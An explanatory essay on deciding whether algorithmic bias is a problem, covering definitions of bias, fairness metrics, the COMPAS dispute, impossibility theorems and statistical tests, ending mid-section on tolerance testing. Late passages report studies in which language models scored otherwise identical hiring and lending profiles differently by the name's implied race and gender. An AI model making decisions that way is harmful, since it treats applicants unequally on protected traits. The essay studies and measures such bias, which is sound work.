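# How to decide whether an algorithmic bias is a problem

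## What "bias" means, and why finding one does not settle what to do

Algorithmic bias is a systematic departure from some standard in what an automated system produces, how well it performs, or how it affects people. These systems range from simple scoring formulas to machine-learning models, which extract patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new ones. Researchers, companies and regulators test such systems by comparing groups of people, and they often find a disparity, meaning a measured difference between the groups in outputs, errors or effects. Finding a disparity does not settle whether anyone should change the system, because some disparities are trivial, some are useful, and the drawbacks of removing others would outweigh the harm they cause.

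The Dutch dating app Breeze shows how different finding a bias can be from deciding what to do about it. Breeze has roughly 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day. A matching algorithm picks the profiles, favouring people whom other users are likely to like back. The company suspected that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones, and raised this with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's non-discrimination authority, which answered in 2023. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the algorithm uses profile texts and past likes, and has no access to photographs or any record of ethnicity.

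Two sensible people could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about what Breeze is responsible for. One could leave the app alone because people may choose whom they date, the Institute itself accepts that the law leaves them free to have ethnic preferences, and the algorithm only passes those preferences on. The other could answer that users of other apps can keep scrolling until they find someone they like, while Breeze users see only a handful of people a day, so the company is selling some of its customers a worse service. The Institute took the second view and told Breeze to prevent the effect.

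### Departure from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) attribute much of the confusion in this area to the word "bias" itself, which some people use to describe and others to criticize. They use what they call an older, more neutral sense, in which a bias is a deviation from a standard. There are then as many kinds of bias as there are kinds of standard. An estimate that misses the true population value has a statistical bias, a judgment that breaks a moral norm has a moral bias, and legal standards define further kinds of bias. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) added that the deviation must be systematic, which excludes errors that fall in no particular direction. In this usage, a problematic bias is one that calls for a response all things considered, and showing that a given bias is problematic takes further argument.

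Danks and London give the example of two occupations. In the American figures they cite, women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions show a large statistical bias relative to the whole population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on how job opportunities ought to be distributed and on how people came to enter the profession or stay out of it. Women have a history of discrimination against them at work and men do not, so a shortage of women is a stronger reason to suspect unfair treatment than a shortage of men. Something unfair could still be keeping men out of speech pathology, but a headcount alone is not enough to establish whether it is.

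When a system learns from such a world, whether its output counts as biased also depends on the standard used. In February 2025, the institute that had advised Breeze found that Facebook's algorithm showed advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). That pattern may match who holds those jobs today, but it clearly departs from the norm that a vacancy should reach anyone who could fill it.

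Developers can also deliberately make a model biased by a statistical standard so that it is unbiased by a moral one. Danks and London imagine a model that allocates health care, whose decisions will shape the future population. To avoid perpetuating current injustices, its developers may train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. They must then defend the distribution they chose.

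The same rule, even one as seemingly neutral as alphabetical order, can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) recalls supervising a university exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z and all but one of them were Asian. The hall had the same desks and light as the others, so the sorting disadvantaged nobody. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards also used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

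Stinson calculates from American census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. A surname's initial is therefore a proxy for ethnicity, meaning that it carries information about ethnicity. It was just as much a proxy in the exam hall, but in Toronto a place near the front of the alphabet had become an advantage.

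### Five places where a bias can enter

Danks and London also sort biases by source. The familiar source is *training data*. If a company trains a self-driving car only on the streets of Pittsburgh but wants it to drive throughout the United States, the car will pick up local driving customs. It may have no statistical bias by the standard of Pittsburgh traffic, which is one reason Danks and London want people to name the standard before calling a system biased.

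*Focus* concerns which of the available information an algorithm uses. Suppose a lender's records include a characteristic that helps predict repayment but that the law forbids lenders to consider. The lender has to choose between a model that departs from a legal standard by using the characteristic and one that departs from a statistical standard by ignoring it, so either model will be biased in one of these senses.

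*Processing* bias lies in the procedure itself. For example, a module added to an autonomous weapon might prevent it from firing at perceived enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The module makes the weapon's decisions differ from those of a neutral targeting rule, as its designers intended.

The other two sources arise in use. *Transfer of context* happens when someone moves a system out of the setting it was designed for, such as from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The patients differ, so its predictions may be wrong, and if its advice on who should get what relies on resources that only the hospital has, that advice may also be morally flawed. *Interpretation* bias comes from a mismatch between what an output means and what its user needs to know. A monitoring system might give each person a "surveillance value", which could represent uncertainty about who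 the person is, the probability that they are doing something worth watching, or their resemblance to past offenders in a database. An operator who mistakes uncertainty for probability will send officers after people only because their photographs are blurred.

Danks and London keep these last two cases on the list, though they could also be called user error, because many complaints about biased algorithms turn out to be of this kind and because the classification affects which remedy will work. Retraining the algorithm won't help an operator who misreads the score.

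### Biases that people choose

Anything that learns from examples needs some bias. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) illustrates this with human vision. A shaded circle on a flat page looks like a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The pattern on the retina would fit a hollow lit from below, or a flat drawing, equally well. A learning algorithm faces the same problem, since many different rules fit any finite set of past cases. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that to predict new cases, rather than just repeat its records, an algorithm needs some basis beyond agreement with those records for preferring one rule to another. Mitchell called that basis a bias.

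The argument shows that learning requires some bias, but it does not justify any particular one. Waters and Honenberger (2025) point out in *AI biases as asymmetries* that at least one of the rules that fit the records will get every new case wrong.

Statisticians go further and pick an estimator that they know to be off-centre, because it errs less overall. The reason is an identity:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

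Here bias is the distance between the estimator's average and the truth, and variance measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Suppose a regulator wants to estimate a small clinic's readmission rate from the records of only ten patients, and the true rate is 20%. The plain proportion has no bias, since it averages 20% over many samples of ten, but its typical error is 12.6 percentage points. If the regulator instead takes the midpoint between that proportion and a national figure of 25%, the estimate averages 22.5%. That is a bias of 2.5 points, but the typical variation between samples halves to 6.3 points. The typical error falls to 6.8 points, a little more than half the original.

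The midpoint's advantage depends on the number of patients and the choice of anchor. With a thousand patients, the plain proportion has a typical error of only 1.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the midpoint. With ten patients and a badly chosen anchor of 75%, the midpoint's error rises to 28 points. Waters and Honenberger argue more generally that the bias has to be of the right kind and size, and that its value is only instrumental, so a model with equally low variance and less bias would normally be better. Even when the method works, the clinic has reason to complain, because the regulator's more reliable estimate makes it look worse, on average, than it is.

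Other deliberate biases aim at fairness, or make up for a fault elsewhere. An earlier version of *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) lists the oversampling of under-represented groups among potentially good biases. Oversampling treats data about different groups differently so that the finished model will serve them more equally. Danks and London describe a similar method for data with a known skew that can't be removed. The developer builds an opposite skew into the processing, which makes the system as a whole unbiased even though the data and the processing are each biased.

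Knowing that a system is biased does little to establish whether the bias is a fault. Judicature's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) illustrates this with two identical dice weighted to land on six. A gambler secretly uses one against people who expect a fair throw. Pupils make the other after their teacher promises the whole class a better grade for more sixes and allows any creative method. The dice have the same statistical bias, but only the gambler has cheated anybody.

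### Whether every departure is a bias

Defining bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad. Waters and Honenberger object that it would make every crime a bias, since crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, as well as the performance of an athlete who fails a team trial. Adding the word "systematic" helps only a little. Johnson mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which is a systematic mistake that nobody would call a bias.

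The replacement comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. Kelly begins with systematic departure from a genuine norm and then observes that typical cases, more specifically, involve a broken symmetry, in which someone or something has treated like cases unlike. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, though there is nothing wrong with it as a coin, and a biased admissions office breaks the symmetry between equally qualified applicants. Waters and Honenberger apply this idea to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". The International Organization for Standardization has a similar definition, quoted in Judicature, which describes bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups fare in comparison with others.

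A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference between the two accounts with a basketball referee who always calls one particular foul the wrong way round, equally often for both teams. If bias is systematic departure from a norm, this referee is biased. Most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased. The symmetry account fits that reaction, because the mistakes affect both teams equally.

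This makes testing more precise, because the tester has to name the two things that should have come out the same. But it does not settle whether the result is acceptable. Symmetry can hold while everyone is treated badly. The same reviewer repeats a football player's remark that the coach Vince Lombardi treated all the players the same, like dogs. Breaking a symmetry can also be right, as when a hospital gives more care to patients at higher risk. Those patients are not "like cases" in the relevant respect, and deciding which respects are relevant requires judgments about medicine and justice.

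Waters and Honenberger offer three reasons why an asymmetry may be unacceptable. It may make part of the system less accurate about what it is meant to represent, it may distribute something unfairly, or it may violate a valid ideal of procedure, such as the rules of probability. A bias can be unacceptable for more than one of these reasons. If a food charity has promised to rank requests by severity of need, but its staff put certain neighbourhoods at the bottom of the list regardless of need, they break the charity's own procedure and treat people unfairly. Investigators can use this scheme to work out what evidence to look for, but they can't use it to settle whether a bias is acceptable. Its three questions are whether the bias is inaccurate, unfair or irregular "in any way that is unacceptable", and what counts as unacceptable is the point in dispute.

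Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has any meaning free of reproach, while Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every neutral use is a misuse. Ordinary usage gives Berker some support. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins its definition of algorithmic bias with "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust". Whether or not the neutral sense is an established meaning, it has a strong practical advantage, because it lets two people agree that a bias exists and then argue about whether it matters, instead of arguing about the word.

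### Counting right and wrong predictions

Much of that argument depends on a few error measures with confusingly similar names, all calculated from one kind of table. Suppose a university uses a model to flag which of 1,000 new students are likely to fail their first year, then waits to see who fails. The figures are invented.

| | Failed the year | Passed the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 40 | 160 |
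| Not flagged | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A "positive" is a student the model flags, even if the flag is bad news. The 40 students in the top row who passed are false positives, and the 80 in the second row who failed are false negatives.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that really has the property (here, failing) | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
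| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 160 / 1,000 = 16% |
| False positive rate | Among those who passed, the share wrongly flagged | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | Among those who failed, the share the model missed | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False positive share | Among everyone, the share wrongly flagged | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
| Precision | Among those flagged, the share flagged correctly | 120 / 160 = 75% |

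The model is right about 880 students in 1,000, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 800. The first model also misses two in five of the students it is meant to find.

The differences between these measures become serious when comparing two groups. Suppose a second group has 1,000 students, 600 of whom fail, and the model makes errors at the same two rates, 5% and 40%. It wrongly flags 20 of the 400 who pass and correctly flags 360 of the 600 who fail, so the false positive share drops to 2% and precision rises to about 95%. An auditor who compares false positive rates will report no disparity, while one who compares precision will report a gap of 20 points, and both calculations are correct. This is an example of the conflict between fairness measures that arises wherever base rates differ.

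Many models produce a score before anyone turns it into a flag, and scores can have one further property, calibration. A calibrated score means the same probability for every group. For example, among students with a score of 30%, about 30 in 100 fail in each group.

None of these figures shows which error is worse. Fazelpour and Danks note that the same code could disadvantage minority students if a university used its predictions to decide on admission or financial aid, but benefit them if it used the predictions to offer support. A false positive denies a student a grant in the first case and brings an unnecessary invitation to a tutorial in the second.

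### An order for the questions

Danks and London call the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased uninformative, because it leaves out which norm the algorithm departs from, how far it departs, what causes the departure, and whether the departure is objectionable. These gaps suggest an order of work. The standard comes first, since a departure can't be measured without one. Size comes next, because the inquiry can end early if the difference is too small to matter. If the difference is large enough to matter, its cause and a fair comparison are both needed to judge whether it harms or wrongs somebody.

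The law may then require a change whatever the system's owner thinks. Where the law leaves the choice open, the owner has to weigh the benefits of mitigation against its drawbacks. Mitigation can mean changing the data, the model, or how people use its output, or reconsidering whether to have such a system at all. Some disagreements will remain after all these steps because people rank the values at stake differently, and the remaining question is then who has the authority to decide.

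## Choosing the standard the system is measured against

An imperfect system will almost always fail some measure of fairness between groups. The model that flagged struggling students, for example, had equal error rates in both groups but unequal precision. An auditor has to decide which quantity should be equal before measuring the disparity.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The most famous argument of this kind was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It computes a score from 1 to 10 from answers to a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, housing and employment. None of the questions are about race, as Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

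ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the American news organisation tested the tool on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared the scores with criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
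| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, the tool had wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. Northpointe, the vendor, answered that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. ProPublica replied that things looked very different from the perspective of defendants whom the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals.

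*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data mistake had led the reporters to put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1%, which a simple correction lowers to 36.2%. The mistake distorted precision but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison stands. Correcting it did not resolve the dispute, because each side had correctly described a different property of the same tool.

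### Why the measures come apart

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an identity connects the two sides' findings. The identity takes only a few steps to derive.

Let p be a group's base rate. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. Precision then determines how many wrong flags accompany the correct ones. At a precision of 70%, for example, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two quantities gives the false positive share. The false positive rate compares the same wrong flags only with the people who do not have the property, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives

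false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
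| Do not have the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

The system is four times as likely to wrongly flag people without the property if they belong to group A rather than group B. The factor of four comes entirely from the base rates, because the odds of having the property are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B.

By the same calculation, if COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate would still have been 38% for black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. So the difference in base rates explains much of the gap that ProPublica found. It does not excuse the gap, partly because the base rates are rates of arrest rather than offending. Chouldechova points out that many offenders are never identified, and that tests like these may be misleading if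 police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another.

A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up equality somewhere else. To bring group A's rate down to 7.5% while keeping precision at 70%, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of the people in group A who have the property. To bring group B's rate up to 30% while still missing only 30%, it would have to flag 240 people there wrongly instead of 60, and its precision would fall to 37%. Chouldechova finds a similar problem in the Broward data, where matching the white false positive rate while keeping precision equal would push the false negative rate for black defendants up to around 70%. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be the better choice, though whether forcing any kind of equality does more good than harm is a separate question.

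### What the theorems exclude

Chouldechova's identity shows that if base rates differ between two groups and a tool flags some people correctly and others wrongly, it cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

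- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the property get the same average score in both groups.

All three criteria can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who have the property, and y the average score of people who do not. Two of the criteria require x and y to be the same in both groups. A group's overall average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. That can hold for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool is certain about everyone and always right. The argument applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of judges would not avoid the conflict.

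These results could be much better. If better information raised the tool's precision to 90% and cut its false negative rate to 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. Every measure would improve for both groups, and the gap between their false positive rates would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, although the ratio between those rates would still be four to one.

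A system can also come close to equality on every measure when base rates are similar. With base rates of 22% and 20%, and the original precision and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 8.5% and 7.5%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. People still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

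Relaxing one of the conditions also makes them easier to satisfy together. Chouldechova found that allowing precision to differ slightly between black and white defendants makes a fairly wide range of error rates possible. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates even in nontrivial cases. The theorems therefore show that fairness is impossible only if fairness requires exact equality on all of these measures.

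### The moral assumption behind each measure

Whether it does depends on why anyone would want each kind of equality. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguish at least six kinds of fairness in that field alone, and Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria. The main ones have different moral motivations:

| What should be equal | Why this might be fair | What it ignores |
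|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Each group should get its proportionate share of whatever the system hands out | Differences in need, merit or risk |
| False positive rate | People who do not have the property have an equal claim not to be flagged | People whom the system misses |
| False negative rate | People who have the property have an equal claim to be found | People whom it flags wrongly |
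| False positive share | Each group should bear wrong flags in proportion to its size | How many of its members could be wrongly flagged at all |
| Precision or calibration | The same flag or score should be equally good evidence about anyone | How the errors affect people |

Equal selection rates, often called statistical parity, are the standard that needs the most justification. When base rates differ between groups, even a system that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would fail to meet it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines what someone must believe to insist on it anyway. The paper distinguishes people's potential at birth, their current abilities, and the records of those abilities. "Life's bias" makes abilities differ from potential, and "measurement bias" makes the records differ from abilities.

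Suppose women appear less likely than men to repay loans. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it against them, which would be measurement bias. Or women may really find repayment harder because they are more often single parents, which would be life's bias. Either way, a woman could say that she is not responsible for the difference. This suggests that lenders should equalise selection rates if and only if the groups have the same potential and differ because of faulty measurement or injustice.

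Hertweck and colleagues reject this rule after testing it on two imaginary cases. In one, pollution causes a painful congenital disorder, and poverty resulting from discrimination forces one group to live near the factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The disadvantaged group receives the treatment more often because of an obvious injustice. Yet equalising the treatment rates would mean withholding it from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who does not, either of which would harm that person without helping anyone else.

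The other case concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mainly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, and this difference is not the result of injustice. Sending the drones wherever they will save the most people gives city residents ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances here, because everyone has the same claim to be saved. They admit that this example is weaker than the one about the disorder, and they would compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

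The disorder example is enough to show that a history of injustice does not automatically make equal selection rates the right standard, even though a utilitarian could reject the flood example. Hertweck and colleagues recommend also looking at how the predictions distribute benefits and harms.

### Coins, rooms and people

Hedden challenges the group measures more generally with an imaginary game. Everyone receives a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if that number is above 50%. Hedden regards this algorithm as perfectly fair, and no other algorithm would predict better.

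Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 60% and 10 with coins labelled 40%. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. The algorithm violates all of Hedden's eleven criteria except calibration, which it satisfies because a coin labelled 60% has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

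The rates differ because room A has clear cases and room B has borderline ones, and any predictor will get borderline cases wrong more often. Hedden concludes that fair predictions don't have to meet any of the ten violated criteria, but accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness and that a fair prediction can be used to make an unfair decision.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes only that coin, and someone could check it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant under the same conditions to measure how often they reoffend, so a tool like COMPAS has to use records of other people. Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers, one that bases a customer's price on the customer's own driving and another that bases it on the accidents of people of similar age and sex.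 The second practice treats the customer as an example of a type, which they consider wrong unless something outweighs it. The practice's benefits might outweigh that wrong only if its mistakes fall proportionately on different groups, so equal error rates could be a requirement of fairness after all.

Their reply has two weaknesses. First, it shows only that such a requirement could exist for predictions based on other people, not that one does. Second, Hedden describes a variant that replaces the coins with ordinary predictions of crime or loan default. If people still go into the rooms at random, error rates can still differ between rooms without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room. Hedden's argument therefore depends more on the random assignment to rooms than on the source of the data.

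Unlike the rooms in Hedden's coin example, race and sex influence people's circumstances, and people have suffered because of their race or sex. Hedden acknowledges this but replies that a single fair case is enough to disprove a universal requirement. That is correct, but someone could still hold the more limited view that error rates should be equal between groups with a history of oppression. The coin example is therefore a good reason for auditors not to treat an unequal error rate as proof of unfairness, but not a reason to stop measuring it.

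### Whether calibration is the exception

Hedden keeps calibration because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Hu objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Calibration by race establishes what a score means on average for black and white defendants, but not that race is the right grouping for interpreting a particular defendant's score.

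*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) gives an example of a score that looks correct for a whole group but is wrong for the men and women in it. Suppose 100 people have a score of 80%, and 80 of them reoffend. If 81 of the people are men, and everyone who reoffends is a man, the score is almost 19 percentage points too low for the men and 80 points too high for the 19 women.

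The same COMPAS rating corresponded to different risks for men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom the tool rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who had heard that the scores meant the same thing for black and white defendants could still have overestimated the risk from a woman of either race.

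Checking more groups will not remove the problem entirely. As Hu points out, one can always define a group made up of the people an imperfect tool got wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. The objection also applies to other group measures. They can still be useful, but anyone who uses them has to justify the choice of groups.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee fairness, because it is too easy to achieve. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a tool could give everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. It would be perfectly calibrated within both groups while scoring people by group membership alone. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

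Whether fairness requires calibration is more contested. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that it does not, because nobody thinks a lack of calibration automatically makes an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased, and algorithms should be held to the same standard. Loi and Heitz give a more useful answer by defining unfairness as a kind of discrimination that makes one group worse off than another, and showing that calibration matters in one use of predictions but not in another.

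In one example, a recommendation service gives each film a score. Users take the score as their probability of enjoying the film and watch it if the score is above 50%. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men will waste time on bad films and miss good ones. Men could be worse off even if error rates were equal. If they mistakenly watched films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while women mistakenly watched films they had a 40% chance of enjoying, men would lose more from the same number of mistakes.

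In the other case, a judge denies parole to everyone rated "high risk". This harms prisoners who stay in prison but would not have reoffended. Loi and Heitz argue that neither sex is worse off if the judge denies parole to the same proportion of men and women who would not reoffend, even if "high risk" means a different probability of reoffending for each sex. Their result depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not reoffend. If one averages it over all prisoners, equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm when men and women reoffend at different rates.

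### Matching the measure to what is at stake

The best general rule is to choose the measure that tracks the burden or benefit people receive from the system. For a penalty, this usually means counting the people who suffer it by mistake. Chouldechova illustrates this with a simple sentencing policy that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. If sentences ranged from zero to twelve months, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that black defendants who did not reoffend received sentences averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants who did not reoffend.

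If a flag leads to help, the false negative rate is usually the more relevant measure, because it is the share of people who needed help but were not flagged for it. When people act on a score for their own benefit, as film viewers do, calibration matters most. Equal selection rates are easiest to justify when everyone has the same claim to a benefit, as in the flood.

The choice of denominator also needs a reason. In the example of groups A and B, the false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%, and the false positive shares are 15% and 6%. The rate fits the complaint of someone who has done nothing wrong and wants the same protection as innocent people elsewhere, while the share fits a concern about how many needless investigations a community has to put up with. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

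Some systems do serious harm through both false positives and false negatives. A tool for finding children at risk can send investigators to a blameless family or leave a child in danger. The people responsible for the system should say which error they consider worse and report the rates of both, because reporting only one would hide the harm done by the other.

Evaluators should make these choices before they see the results. With eleven criteria available, someone who wants to approve or condemn a tool can probably find one that supports their view. A written plan should name the groups, the outcome that counts as having the property, the cut-off score for a flag, and the measure, and say whose burden the measure represents. The cut-off belongs in the plan because people disputed it in the COMPAS case, where some critics said ProPublica should have flagged only scores above 7. Chouldechova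 found that the error rates were still significantly unequal at that level, but ProPublica would have been in a stronger position if both sides had agreed on the cut-off beforehand.

An auditor may later learn something that makes the original measure look wrong, for example that a flag meant to get people help has started to delay their payments. The auditor can then change the measure, but should explain why and publish the results under both measures.

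## Telling a minor difference from one that matters

Once auditors have chosen a measure, they will almost always find some gap between groups, even when a system treats the groups alike. They then need to know whether the gap is real, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one like it, and whether it is large enough to matter. They need to check both because a real gap can be tiny, and a gap that looks large can be mostly due to chance.

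### Real gaps and large gaps

In these three invented cases, a system approves or selects people from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | People in each group | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 60.0% | 59.7% | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 99.5% |
| Job applicants selected | 30% | 22% | 100 | 8 | −4 to 20 | 73% |
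| Insurance claims approved | 98% | 96% | 10,000 | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 98% |

The 95% interval is a range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, and the standard error depends on the two groups' rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the number of people in each, n₁ and n₂:

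standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the loans, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points, so the observed gap is about 4.3 standard errors from zero. That is well above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the gap amounts to only three loans per thousand applicants, and a bank could reasonably leave it alone. That judgment depends on what the system allocates, because if it were emergency treatment, few people would call the same gap of 3,000 extra refusals per million people trivial.

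The gap between the job applicants is more than 25 times as large, but its confidence interval includes zero. With only 100 people in each group, a fair process could produce a gap like this by chance. With about 230 people in each group, the same rates would give a statistically significant gap. But the employer can't conclude that the process is fair, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 20 points.

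Readers can't tell a minor difference from one that matters if a study reports only the gap. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 28 published results on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 21 had no estimate of how much they might vary.

Auditors can also compare a gap with the wrong measure of noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models make hiring, lending and medical decisions about profiles that were identical except for a name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs on the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the spread of six random numbers is on average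 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from comparing six scores with two.

After correcting the mistake, Morla and colleagues still found that names suggesting white men consistently scored lowest in four of their hiring tests. The effect was between 0.16 and 0.31 of a standard deviation of the models' ordinary variation from one call to the next. The difference is probably real, but it is smaller than the noise in any single decision.

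### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test of a difference's size is the four-fifths rule, which American regulators adopted for hiring in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and treats a ratio below 80% as notable. A ratio that low can prompt an investigation, but does not by itself show that an employer has broken the law.

The ratio does not reflect sample size. The employer in the table fails because 22% is only 73% of 30%, but it would have passed if it had selected two more people from group B. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows the American guidance in counting a disparity only if it is also statistically significant. The employer's disparity does not meet that requirement.

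The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The insurer in the table approves 98% of claims from group A and 96% from group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.98, so the insurer passes comfortably. But it refuses 2% of claims from group A and 4% from group B, a ratio of 0.5, so it fails if the auditor compares refusals. Both calculations are correct, but the auditor should compare refusals if those are what cause the harm.

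For the same reason, the rule is lenient when most people succeed and strict when few do. Approval rates of 98% and 79% pass, even though one group is refused more than ten times as often as the other. Selection rates of 1.0% and 0.7% fail, although the gap is the same 0.3 points that looked negligible for the loans. The strictness may be right if the places are valuable, but the rule doesn't take their value into account.

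There is also no strong reason to set the threshold at 80%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the figure to legal precedent and tradition, and know of no evidence that it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. To show how much the choice matters, they returned to an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified résumés for real job advertisements. When they compared résumés with white men's and Black men's names among the top 50 candidates, the ratio fell below 80% in 55% of cases, but below 67% in only 21%.

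The lower threshold comes from a significance test, and is the largest ratio that would still be significant with 50 candidates in each group. That does not make it a better guide to which differences matter. With 500 candidates in each group, the same test would put the threshold at about 90%, but a larger sample does not make people more sensitive to unfairness.

### Testing against a tolerance

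Auditors can deal with size and uncertainty together by setting a tolerance, the largest disparity they will accept, before they measure anything. A tolerance of 5 points creates a band from −5 to +5, and they compare the interval for the gap with that band:

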